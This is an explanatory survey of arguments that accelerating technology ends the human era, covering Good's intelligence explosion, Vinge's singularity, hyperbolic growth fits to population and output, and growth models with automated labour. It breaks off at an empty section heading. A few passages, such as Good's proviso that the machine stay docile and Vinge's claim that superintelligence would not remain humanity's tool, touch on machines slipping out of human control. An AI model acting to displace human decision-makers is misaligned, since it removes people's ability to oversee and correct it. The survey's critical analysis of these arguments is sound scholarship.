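# Collapse and Post-Human Transition: The Arguments from Accelerating Technology

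## What the arguments claim and how they fit together

Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have argued that accelerating technology will end the human period of history. In the full argument, progress speeds up, machines take over making and improving machines, people lose their place first as workers and then as decision-makers, and growth runs into the limits of the planet. After this post-human transition, human beings would no longer be the main agents, workers or decision-makers of civilisation. Few writers defend every part of the argument. Some care only about artificial intelligence and others only about ecology. Many of them use the word "singularity", which has at least four meanings.

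### Early statements

The version that later writers cite as the oldest is a second-hand account of a remark by John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician behind game theory and much early computing. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), which recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. His paraphrase is one sentence long, gives no mechanism or date, and does not mention thinking machines. It comes straight after a worry of von Neumann's that people might lose interest in abstract science. Ulam also mentions that von Neumann had wrongly thought a new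 calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his reasoning does not depend on the date. He did not intend the article as a warning, and he opened it by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make,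 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. Vinge read von Neumann as having ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Besides a computer program, he listed large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain as possible routes to superhuman intelligence.

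Vinge's essay already contains much of the later argument. He expected automation to take higher and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived. He argued that competition would defeat any ban, because a country that forbade an advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also argued that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought physical extinction was possible, but not necessarily the scariest outcome.

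### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Technological progress accelerates, so that the rate of growth itself rises.
2. Machines come to produce and improve themselves.
3. Human labour, and the institutions that rest on it, lose their function.
4. Growth meets the limits of the planet.
5. Something else replaces human beings.

Premise 4 has a separate origin. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) traces public worry about it to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, which are about pesticides, population and resources, not ultraintelligent machines.

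No premise follows from the one before it. Progress can accelerate with people doing all the work. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of very long-run history, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this model produces faster and faster growth without any thinking machines. Vinge himself described a world in which premise 2 fails. If nobody managed to automate the design of complex hardware, performance would level off. People would have very powerful machines and a golden age, but progress would end.

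Even if machines build and improve machines, people may still have work, because customers want a human nurse or the law requires a human judge. If wages vanished, parliaments and shareholders could still direct automatic factories, so the loss of labour's function does not by itself end institutions. Neither loss would necessarily heat the planet, because an automated economy could produce the same quantity of goods every year with less energy than before and never reach a natural limit.

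The last step is just as weak. Growth that meets a limit may level off with people still in charge, which is close to what Bostrom calls a plateau. He doubts a plateau could last, since a permanent one would need either a barrier to every technology that leads beyond it or a worldwide refusal to develop them that nobody ever broke. Growth may also overshoot the limit and crash, but the survivors would be human, and nobody would have taken their place.

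Some of the premises could also hold even if earlier ones fail. Ordinary industry, owned and staffed by humans, could damage the biosphere badly enough to satisfy premise 4, and machines could take control of civilisation long before anyone ran short of land. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier steps hold, should give all five together about 33 per cent. The same person might rationally give replacement alone a higher figure, because it could happen in other ways. Timing is a separate claim. Bostrom points out that believers in the singularity usually expect the transition both to be sudden and to come within a few decades, and that these are logically distinct claims; a sudden change could be centuries away.

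### Obsolescence, collapse and replacement

Premises 3, 4 and 5 describe different misfortunes, and writers on the subject slide easily from one to another.

Horses are the standard case of obsolescence, the loss of an economic function because something else does the job at lower cost. As engines got cheaper, owners bred fewer horses, even though horses could pull ploughs and carts as well as before. Transport and farming grew in the meantime, and people still keep horses, mostly for sport and company.

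In the depression of the 1930s, factories closed and people who knew how to run them were out of work because spending had fallen, not because a rival had learned to do their jobs more cheaply. Output fell even though everyone's skills and most of the machinery were intact. Collapse means a large, fast and lasting fall in output, population or ecosystem function, and the 1930s are a mild example because output recovered. Bostrom stresses the importance of recovery. He treats even a worldwide breakdown of civilisation as potentially recoverable, unlike extinction, and notes that every past collapse was local, with other societies left to carry on.

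Grey squirrels, introduced from America, have replaced red squirrels in most of the woods of England and Wales, but the woods themselves have not collapsed. An ecologist who measured only the woods' total growth, or the total number of squirrels, might notice very little change. A post-human civilisation could look similar from outside, because its output could rise every year with no people in it.

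One of these can lead to another. Horses depended on their owners for feed and breeding, so their numbers soon fell once they were no longer needed for work. Whether people are in the same position, or would keep a claim on what the economy produces through property and votes, depends on ownership and power, and premise 3 does not settle it.

"Posthuman" needs care for the same reason. Bostrom applies it to any radical change in the human condition, including changes in population size or life expectancy. People who lived for a thousand years could therefore qualify, but they would not have gone through a post-human transition in the sense used here if they still governed themselves.

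### Output, capital and labour

Premises 1 to 3 use a few terms from economics. Output is the total money value of everything an economy produces in a year. Producing it takes labour, which is the work people do, and capital, which is the stock of machines, buildings and software produced by earlier work. Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that owners can increase the stock by investing part of each year's output in it. Labour can't be accumulated this way, or only very slowly, because investment can't quickly produce more adult workers. Premise 2 claims, in effect, that machines able to do human work would remove this difference.

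The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers. If an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60, the share is 60 per cent. If output rises to 300 and workers receive 90, their share halves to 30 per cent even though their income rises by half. So a falling labour share means that labour matters less to production, but it does not necessarily mean that workers are poorer.

A quantity that grows 3 per cent a year has a doubling time of about 23 years. At 30 per cent, the doubling time is about two and a half years. Growth of 30 per cent a year is the usual threshold for explosive growth, and is roughly ten times the recent rate for the world economy.

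### Growth curves and the singular date

Growth is exponential when the amount added is proportional to the amount already there. The percentage growth rate then stays constant, and so does the doubling time. A logistic curve starts out almost the same but flattens as it nears a ceiling. Ord's version is dY/dt = kY − kY²/K, where K is the ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the logistic's percentage growth rate is still 99 per cent of its initial value, so the two curves are hard to tell apart from early data.

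In hyperbolic growth, the unfamiliar kind, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

Take an economy with output Y that obeys

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where a is a constant and b measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the rate climbs with output. To find the singular date, add up the time that each small gain takes, from today's output Y₀ all the way to infinity. A gain of dY takes dY/(aY^(1+b)), and the sum comes to 1/(b × aY₀^b). Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate,

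time to the singular date = 1/(b × present growth rate).

If growth starts at 3 per cent and b = 0.5, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The time is finite because every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by the square root of two. Successive doublings therefore take about 19.5 years, 13.8, 9.8, 6.9 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 67 years.

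| Years from now | Output, hyperbolic (today = 1) | Growth rate, hyperbolic | Output, steady 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.3% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| 60 | 100 | 30% | 6.0 |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% | 7.2 |

The acceleration is hard to notice for the first twenty years, and growth becomes explosive only in year 60, less than seven years before the end. The end date is also very sensitive to b. It is 333 years away if b = 0.1, but only 33 years away if b = 1. Using the formula therefore requires a good estimate of b, but fits to historical data give conflicting evidence on whether b is stable.

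Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applied the same formula to machines. He used processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a crude measure of machine intelligence, and assumed that human intelligence was a hundred times greater. Ordinary exponential growth closes that gap in about ten years. From then on the machines do the engineering, b becomes 1, and the singularity follows only 2.2 years later. He offered the twelve-year total as an illustration, and it can hardly be more than that, since the estimates he cites of the brain's computing power span some twelve orders of magnitude.

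Using these models does not require believing in the infinity they predict, and Ord doubts that anyone working on them does. The singular date marks a time before which something missing from the equation must take over. Ord also shows that rising growth rates do not imply a singular date. If output obeys dY/dt = Y log Y, it eventually grows faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity at any finite date. Real improvement also comes in rounds that each take time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the next would be astonishing, but Ord points out that it could continue indefinitely without becoming hyperbolic.

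### Four meanings of a break

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reduces careful accounts of the singularity to three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Discontinuity is the slippery one.

The word "singularity" can mean the mathematical singularity just described, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes as infinite progress in finite time. This is a property of an equation, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) records two readings of it. Either the growth cannot last in a finite system, or a great transition is coming. Kendiukhov takes the second view and treats the infinite value as a convenient stand-in for a change of regime. The first seems safer. An equation with no term for a limit cannot be used to predict what happens at the limit, and a slowdown would be as consistent with it as a revolution. One equation fitted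 to output per person put the singularity in 2005, near the financial crisis of 2008, but *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* calls such a match essentially a coincidence.

Economists more often have in mind a new growth regime, a shift from one long period of roughly steady growth to another at a very different rate. Bostrom cites the coming of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution as times when the doubling time of the world economy fell drastically. Growth remained finite both times. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might well take this form, with growth climbing from a human-speed exponential to a much faster machine-speed one and later flattening out. A move from doubling every twenty years to doubling every two would feel like a break to anybody living through it, even without a mathematical singularity.

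Vinge's essay mostly uses a third sense, a limit to prediction. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", and *The Singularity Controversy* compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which no outside observer can see. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that if nothing carries over from before to after, nobody can say even whether salvation or annihilation is more likely. This is a problem for the five-premise argument, because a person who claims total ignorance of what follows the singularity cannot also claim to know that humans lose their place. The ignorance is probably not total. In an online debate about Vinge's idea, preserved as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor replied that creatures with no grasp of human thought still predict the human behaviour that matters to them,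 and that people might be able to do the same with their successors. The limit also depends on the observer's position. *Can Intelligence Explode?* asks whether anyone inside an explosion would notice it if everything, observers included, sped up together.

Finally, a break can be a change in who is in charge, which is the sense that a post-human transition requires. Such a change need not come with any particular pattern of growth. Kendiukhov distinguishes a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time, from a weak one, in which machines merely overtake people, and notes that growth before the weak kind could be linear or slower. A society could gradually hand over its decisions to machines during a century of 2 per cent growth. Human owners and voters could also stay in control throughout a growth explosion, though there are arguments that they would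 not keep that control for long.

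## Does history show growth accelerating towards a break?

The evidence for premise 1 comes mostly from long historical series. Since 1960 a few researchers have fitted curves to world population, world output or lists of inventions, and extrapolated them. They wanted to know whether b in the equation dY/dt = aY^(1+b) was above zero for most of history and, if so, when the curve reaches infinity. Most of their dates fall between 2026 and about 2080. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them used the same data, and any hyperbola with b near 1 reaches infinity within decades once growth is a few per cent a year.

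### Population and ideas

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the first well-known fit in *Science* in 1960. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) explains that they began with an odd feature of exponential growth. If two villages each grow at 1 per cent a year, the two together also grow at 1 per cent, so the model leaves out any contact between people. But people compete for land and copy each other's inventions, and a larger population has more of both kinds of contact. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate depend on the size of the population. Fitted to 2,000 years of estimates, their equation had b close to 1 and world population reaching infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman suspects that they first settled on the date somewhat informally and fitted the rest around it.

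As of early October 2026, that Friday is five weeks away. When b is 1, the growth rate in any year is one divided by the number of years left, so on this curve population would have been growing by about 13 per cent a year in 2019, when it actually grew by about 1 per cent. The table uses population figures collected in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the growth rates are calculated from them.

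| Period | World population (billions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1600 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.04% |
| 1600 to 1804 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.25% |
| 1804 to 1927 | 1 to 2 | 0.6% |
| 1927 to 1960 | 2 to 3 | 1.2% |
| 1960 to 1974 | 3 to 4 | 2.1% |
| 1974 to 1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.7% |
| 1987 to 1999 | 5 to 6 | 1.5% |

So the acceleration was real and very large, and it ended around 1970. Von Foerster and his colleagues published ten years before the turn.

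Michael Kremer's 1993 paper proposed an economic mechanism based on three assumptions. Income per person stays at subsistence level, because any surplus goes into feeding more children. Output depends on the number of workers and on technology. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, since twice as many people have twice as many good ideas and everyone can use them. The first two assumptions tie population to technology, so that a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises population by a fixed percentage. With the third assumption, the growth rate of population must be proportional to population itself, which gives the hyperbola with b = 1.

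Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, checking how well the population at one date explained the growth rate up to the next. Using data up to 1960, he estimated b at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Combined with the 2 per cent growth of the 1960s, this estimate puts the singular date about 41 years later (1/(1.22 × 0.02)), in the 2000s.

Kremer also drew evidence from societies that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his finding that, among societies without contact, those that started with more people reached higher levels of technology and higher population densities. This supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, without relying on the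 shape of an ancient growth curve. But there are only a handful of cases, and the land masses also differed in the crops and animals available to farmers.

### Kurzweil's curves and lists of milestones

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the best-known version of the argument. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he supported this with the falling price of computation since about 1900, and with lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, that come closer and closer together. He dated the singularity to 2045, and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

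Kendiukhov associates Kurzweil with double-exponential growth, the kind that Ord's equation dY/dt = Y log Y produces. Unlike a hyperbola, this curve never reaches infinity, and nothing special happens to it in 2045. Kurzweil got that year by choosing a threshold he thought large enough to count as a break, and a multiple of a thousand or a trillion would give a different year.

The price of computation is also a poor guide to everything else, because one part of a system can improve enormously without doing much for the whole. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson observed that computers had doubled in power for their price every couple of years, while people typing documents noticed only a small improvement.

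Lists of milestones cover more ground, but they depend on what the compiler chooses to include. François Meyer, a French writer whom Roodman credits as perhaps the first to describe the acceleration, used just four dates for human history in 1947: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.5, and if that continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing near 2190. Johansen and Sornette cite a later list of fourteen economic crises, which starts with the Neolithic and Egypt, moves through Greece, Rome, Byzantium and the Netherlands, has four entries for Britain between 1775 and 1935, and ends in the United States in 1975. Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou found that these crises accelerate regularly towards 2080, give or take 30 years, with a tiny probability that the pattern arose by chance. But that probability applies to the spacing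 of the dates and takes their selection as given, and the list includes no Chinese crises. Historians also know far more about the nineteenth century than about the ninth century BCE, so a list based on what they know will have more entries near the present even if change has not sped up.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected milestone lists himself, objected that logistic curves fit many of the same series. If the running total of milestones follows a logistic, the gaps between milestones shrink until the total reaches half its ceiling, then lengthen again in mirror image. Someone living near the halfway point would see the same crowding that Kurzweil saw. The objection works well against milestones and any single technology, but less well against population and output, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic can only fall, and the growth rate of world population rose for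 more than three centuries. To reproduce that rise, Modis would need to add several logistics together, each steeper than the one before, which leaves open whether another will follow.

### A shared date around 2052

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette were physicists who had already studied how materials break and how stock markets crash. They used United Nations population estimates from year 0 to 1998, the economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the same period, and several share indices, including a version of the Dow Jones average extended back to 1790.

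Johansen and Sornette first fitted a plain hyperbola with a free end date, which gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index of American shares. They thought these dates unreliable, because many quite different curves fitted such noisy data almost equally well. So they fitted a log-periodic curve, in which growth swings above and below the trend in cycles that get shorter by a fixed ratio as the end date approaches. The narrowing gaps between the peaks help to locate that date. The best such curve for population ended in 2056, although a second solution ended in 2079. They then refitted the curve to eight versions of the population series, most of them with a few points trimmed from one end. Seven gave dates within 2052 ± 10, and the exception was the version that stopped in 1970, before the slowdown.

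The ± 10 therefore measures how far the date moves when a few points are left out. It doesn't cover the larger doubt about whether the wobble exists. The series has only three population figures from before 1500, and the curve has seven constants to fit. The Dow Jones fit, which ended in 2053, is less independent as confirmation than it looks. Johansen and Sornette arrived at it after discarding most of their candidate fits, usually because the constants lay outside ranges they had based partly on earlier crashes.

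They also gave a theoretical reason for expecting one date for everything. Let technology A and capital K feed each other:

dA/dt = bA^θ K^β  and  dK/dt = aA^(1−α) K^α

Here a and b are constants (this b differs from the earlier one), θ measures how much existing technology helps research, β measures how much capital helps it, and α is the weight of capital in production. Technology alone explodes only if θ exceeds 1. If capital grows alongside it, θ + β above 1 is enough, and both reach infinity on the same date. This makes a shared date plausible if there is an explosion.

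Unusually for this literature, the fit yielded predictions that could be checked within twenty years. It predicted that the Dow Jones would reach between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To meet the 2026 prediction, it then had to rise by 150% in about two and a half years. Johansen and Sornette had told readers to be very cautious about extrapolations closer to the singular date, but the index fell behind their predictions decades before that date.

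Their treatment of population is harder to check. They knew that population growth had peaked in 1970 and compared this to a coin spinning on a table, which whirs faster and faster until friction stops it just before its speed would become infinite in the equations. They read the slowdown as an early sign of the transition, 80 years before the singular date, a gap equal to 4 per cent of the 2,000 years they studied. They may be right, but then both continued acceleration and a slowdown would confirm the theory. Their scenarios for what follows include a severe recession, a settled economy based on knowledge, and the colonisation of other planets.

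### World output with random shocks

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought that his predecessors had mishandled chance. Most of them drew a smooth curve and treated every miss as a separate error. But an epidemic in the year 1000 does more than push one data point off the curve. It leaves fewer people to have ideas, and so lowers growth for centuries afterwards. Roodman's model lets shocks carry forward in this way. Informally,

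growth rate = sY^b + δ + ε

where s is a constant, δ stands for steady outside influences such as the wearing-out of machines, and ε is a random shock at every instant. Instead of one curve, the model produces a spread of possible histories, and most of the actual observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of that spread.

Roodman estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using world output since 10,000 BCE. Starting from 2019 output, the model's median date for the explosion is 2047. The probability that it never comes is about 10^−69 in the model, which does not account for the planet's limits or for parents deciding to have fewer children. Roodman writes that the outcome "seems crazy". He takes it as a sign that output may still rise a great deal, most plausibly because of AI, or that the human system may implode if it undermines something it needs, such as natural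 resources.

Recent growth is too slow to fit well. For a hyperbola with b = 0.55 to reach infinity in the 28 years from 2019 to 2047, output should have been growing at about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent a year, in 2019. This estimate is rough because it ignores the shocks and δ. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year, not much more than half the required rate.

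Roodman's best argument is theoretical. He treats acceleration as normal and steady growth as the thing to explain, the reverse of most economists' approach. If every input to production, including people and technology, expands when output expands, steady positive growth almost never occurs in the standard equations. Economists get it by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. In one of his simulations, population starts at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117. The economy stays nearly flat for a long time and then explodes around 1800, a date he arranged by choosing the starting value. When the other inputs start at 0.03107 instead, the same economy falls into permanent poverty.

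Economists conclude from the growing number of researchers needed for each advance that new ideas are getting harder to find. This does not make a constant level of output stable either. Roodman measures the effect with a parameter φ, which is negative when each discovery makes the next one harder. American data suggest that φ is about −3, but with his illustrative values for the other parameters, constant output is unstable for any φ above −9. The argument assumes that population responds to output, which it no longer does in rich countries in the way it once did.

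### Hanson's sequence of growth regimes

Robin Hanson, who had given Johansen and Sornette DeLong's output figures, read them differently, as a sequence of growth regimes with abrupt changes of speed between them. In the IEEE Spectrum article he counts three regimes for the human economy. Hunters and gatherers grew from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people in 2 million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. The step to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and the step to industry by about 60, and each took less time than one doubling under the old regime.

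Hanson writes that if a third step resembled the first two, the world economy would go from doubling every 15 years to doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own ratios give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Either rate would be far beyond explosive growth. He estimates the timing by counting doublings. The hunting economy doubled nine times before the change and the farming economy seven times, while the industrial economy had already doubled ten times when he wrote, so the next step looks overdue. If he instead uses an earlier era of animal brain growth, which had sixteen doublings, the step should come by around 2075. He thinks only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could have so large an effect.

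Two steps are very little to go on. If we assume that 250 and 60 are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent range for the next draw runs from a slowdown by a factor of about 50,000 to a speed-up by a factor of about 800 million. Hanson's two ratios look similar, but two are too few to tell whether that is a law or a coincidence. The first ratio also depends on the assumption that hunters multiplied at a steady rate between two very uncertain totals. Extending the list backwards adds cases only if we treat the growth of brains, or of the universe, as the same sort of thing as the growth of an economy, and Hanson calls those earlier eras very speculative. He defends the exercise by arguing that past transitions are among the few concrete guides available. That seems a fair reason to take another step seriously, but not much of a reason to expect one by 2075.

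A series of growth regimes could still lead to a singularity. Roodman notes that if every regime were many times faster than the last and ended after a similar number of doublings, the transitions between them would come closer and closer together and converge on a finite date. But DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with Shalizi, a statistician, that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and doubts that people will see so profound a change happen so fast again. DeLong compiled the output series that Hanson, Johansen and Sornette all used.

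### The dispute over the ancient figures

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, traces the early numbers to their sources. He reports that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other early figures partly reflect their compilers' own theories of how populations grow, so a curve fitted to them may simply reproduce those theories. Johansen and Sornette similarly admit that the population statistics of past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression.

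Garfinkel also examined archaeological series that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate population. He judged the best-grounded of his datasets to be weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He thinks Kremer gives too much credit to invention, since farmers before 1500 also grew more food by clearing land and acquiring crops and animals from elsewhere. He concludes that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a 10,000-year trend.

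Whether growth appears to accelerate depends heavily on the early population estimates. If the population grew from Hanson's 4 million at the start of farming, some 10,000 years ago, to Johansen and Sornette's 300 million in year 0, the average growth rate was about 0.05 per cent a year. Over the next 1,600 years, according to the table above, it was 0.04 per cent. On these figures, growth did not accelerate between the start of farming and 1600. This result deserves little trust because the inputs are guesses, but the same is true of results that do show acceleration.

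Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, and Roodman replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. Christiano argued from an estimate that world population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the preceding 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. He granted that if the figure for year 0 is badly wrong and the later growth was only twofold, the implied earlier increase is a believable hundredfold and the argument largely fails. He was provisionally willing to discard the data for that period. He did not think this helped the rival theory, because a model with three separate exponentials has more constants to adjust and should fit better for that reason alone. The data after 1500, the best available, also show growth climbing over several centuries instead of jumping from one steady rate to another.

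Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much like that, especially as it spread unevenly around the world. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also boosted growth in the Old World after 1500, which was something of a fluke.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when any b above zero produces a singular date. Garfinkel's own fit to population data up to 1700 gave a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes exponential growth, but it also includes many hyperbolas and stops just short of Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel added that with data this bad, the result hardly counts as evidence either way.

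Roodman also conceded that growth may accelerate in episodes, possibly all of them in the past. When he fitted his model only to output before 1700, it put the probability of output as high as that of 1820 at about 0.1, so random shocks around a smooth hyperbola do not easily explain the Industrial Revolution. The two sides moved closer during the debate. Garfinkel called the one-off transition at least comparably plausible, but not clearly better. Christiano summed up his view of further acceleration as "maybe, maybe not". Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to the same debate, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

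Everyone accepts that the growth rate rose from about 1500 to the middle of the twentieth century. This shows that growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is not a law of nature. But it is only one episode, and a predicted date for a break, such as 2047 or 2052, needs support from the older figures or a theory.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's model suggests that population stopped following the hyperbola because people stopped turning extra income into extra children. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of Roodman's work, explains that for most of history a better way to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people living about as poorly as before. In the last century or so, women in most countries have had fewer children while living standards have risen. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late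 2010s, according to figures in Roodman's paper. One explanation he cites, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain both why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. Before about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported a larger population, and more people produced more ideas. Then the demographic transition, the shift to small families, broke the link between output and population. Capital and technology still increased each other, but without extra people this feedback was too weak to make growth accelerate. Output per person in the most advanced economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2 per cent a year. Davidson attributes the steadiness to a rising number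 of researchers balancing the rising amount of research that each further advance took.

Davidson's date of 1880 refers to the leading economies, whereas growth in world population peaked around 1970. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), a popular Slate Star Codex essay, plots the doubling time of the world economy and finds that for most of history it fell along a nearly straight line towards zero in the early twenty-first century. Poor countries went through the transition later than rich ones, so a world total would turn later than the leading economies did, and the 1880 date need not conflict with the later dates for the world.

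The account explains both the rise and the levelling-off with one mechanism. It also explains why von Foerster's date could look reasonable in 1960 and absurd by 2000. It does not settle Garfinkel's dispute, because a loop that ran strongly only after 1500 would have ended in the same way. The account also implies that, if nothing else changes, slowing population growth will probably slow growth in the number of researchers, and growth in output per person should then decline. Davidson regards stagnation as highly plausible for this reason.

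On this reading, the loop stopped because there were too few people to sustain it, and machines might be able to take their place. If machines could do the work of researchers and other workers, more output could buy more machines, which could produce more ideas and more output. Parents chose to have fewer children as they got richer, but that would not limit the number of machines. Davidson concludes that such a loop makes growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The historical series can't settle how likely it is, because human beings produced the ideas throughout the period they cover. It depends on how completely machines can take over production and research, and on whether the tasks left to people slow down the rest.

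## Why automating labour and research could change the growth rate

Economists model the effect of automation on growth by dropping one assumption from their standard growth equations, that investment cannot buy more labour. The equations give a fairly clear result if machines can do every task. Most of the dispute is about what happens if machines can do nearly every task, and how long the last few would take to automate.

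### Why growth settles when labour is fixed

The usual starting point is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A stands for technology, meaning how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce. The exponent α is capital's weight in production, and one third is a common value. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

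If owners invest a share s of output each year, and a share δ of the capital stock wears out, then

growth rate of capital = s × Y/K − δ

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a saving rate s of 20 per cent, a depreciation rate δ of 5 per cent and a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. Y/K is then 0.4, and capital grows by 3 per cent a year. If labour and technology stay fixed, output grows more slowly than capital, so Y/K falls. When it reaches 0.25, all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. A country that saves more also stops growing, but at a higher level of output.

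Better technology keeps growth going. If A improves at a steady rate g, output and capital eventually both grow at g/(1−α), so technical progress of 1.3 per cent a year produces growth of about 2 per cent. But technology comes from research, and research needs people too. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review written at the research organisation Epoch AI, takes its measure of the return to research, r, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. r is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. For the American economy as a whole it is about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25 per cent. To keep technology improving by 1.3 per cent a year, research effort has to grow by about 4 per cent a year. A country with a stable population can't keep increasing its number of researchers that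 fast.

### When machines supply the labour

Now suppose that a machine costing c can do anything a worker can do. Owners keep a share α of their capital as ordinary equipment and put the rest into machine workers, which is the most productive split. Once these far outnumber the human workers, L is roughly (1−α)K/c, and

Y = A × (αK)^α × ((1−α)K/c)^(1−α) = A × m × K

where m is a constant that depends on α and c. Output is now proportional to capital. Y/K no longer falls as capital accumulates, so growth does not fade.

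With Jones and Tonetti's values, and Y/K still at 0.4, the economy would then grow by only 3 per cent a year, as before, but this growth could continue without any technical progress. Growth of 30 per cent would need Y/K to be 1.75, which means much cheaper or more productive machines.

Technical progress supplies the acceleration. If A improves at rate g, the growth rate becomes

growth rate of output = g + s × m × A − δ

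and it rises as A rises. Starting from Y/K of 0.4, technical progress of 1 per cent a year would take about 145 years to bring growth to 30 per cent. Progress of 5 per cent a year would take about 26. The equation guarantees acceleration, but whether anyone alive today would see much of it depends on research, and hence on whether machines can do that as well.

### When acceleration becomes a singularity

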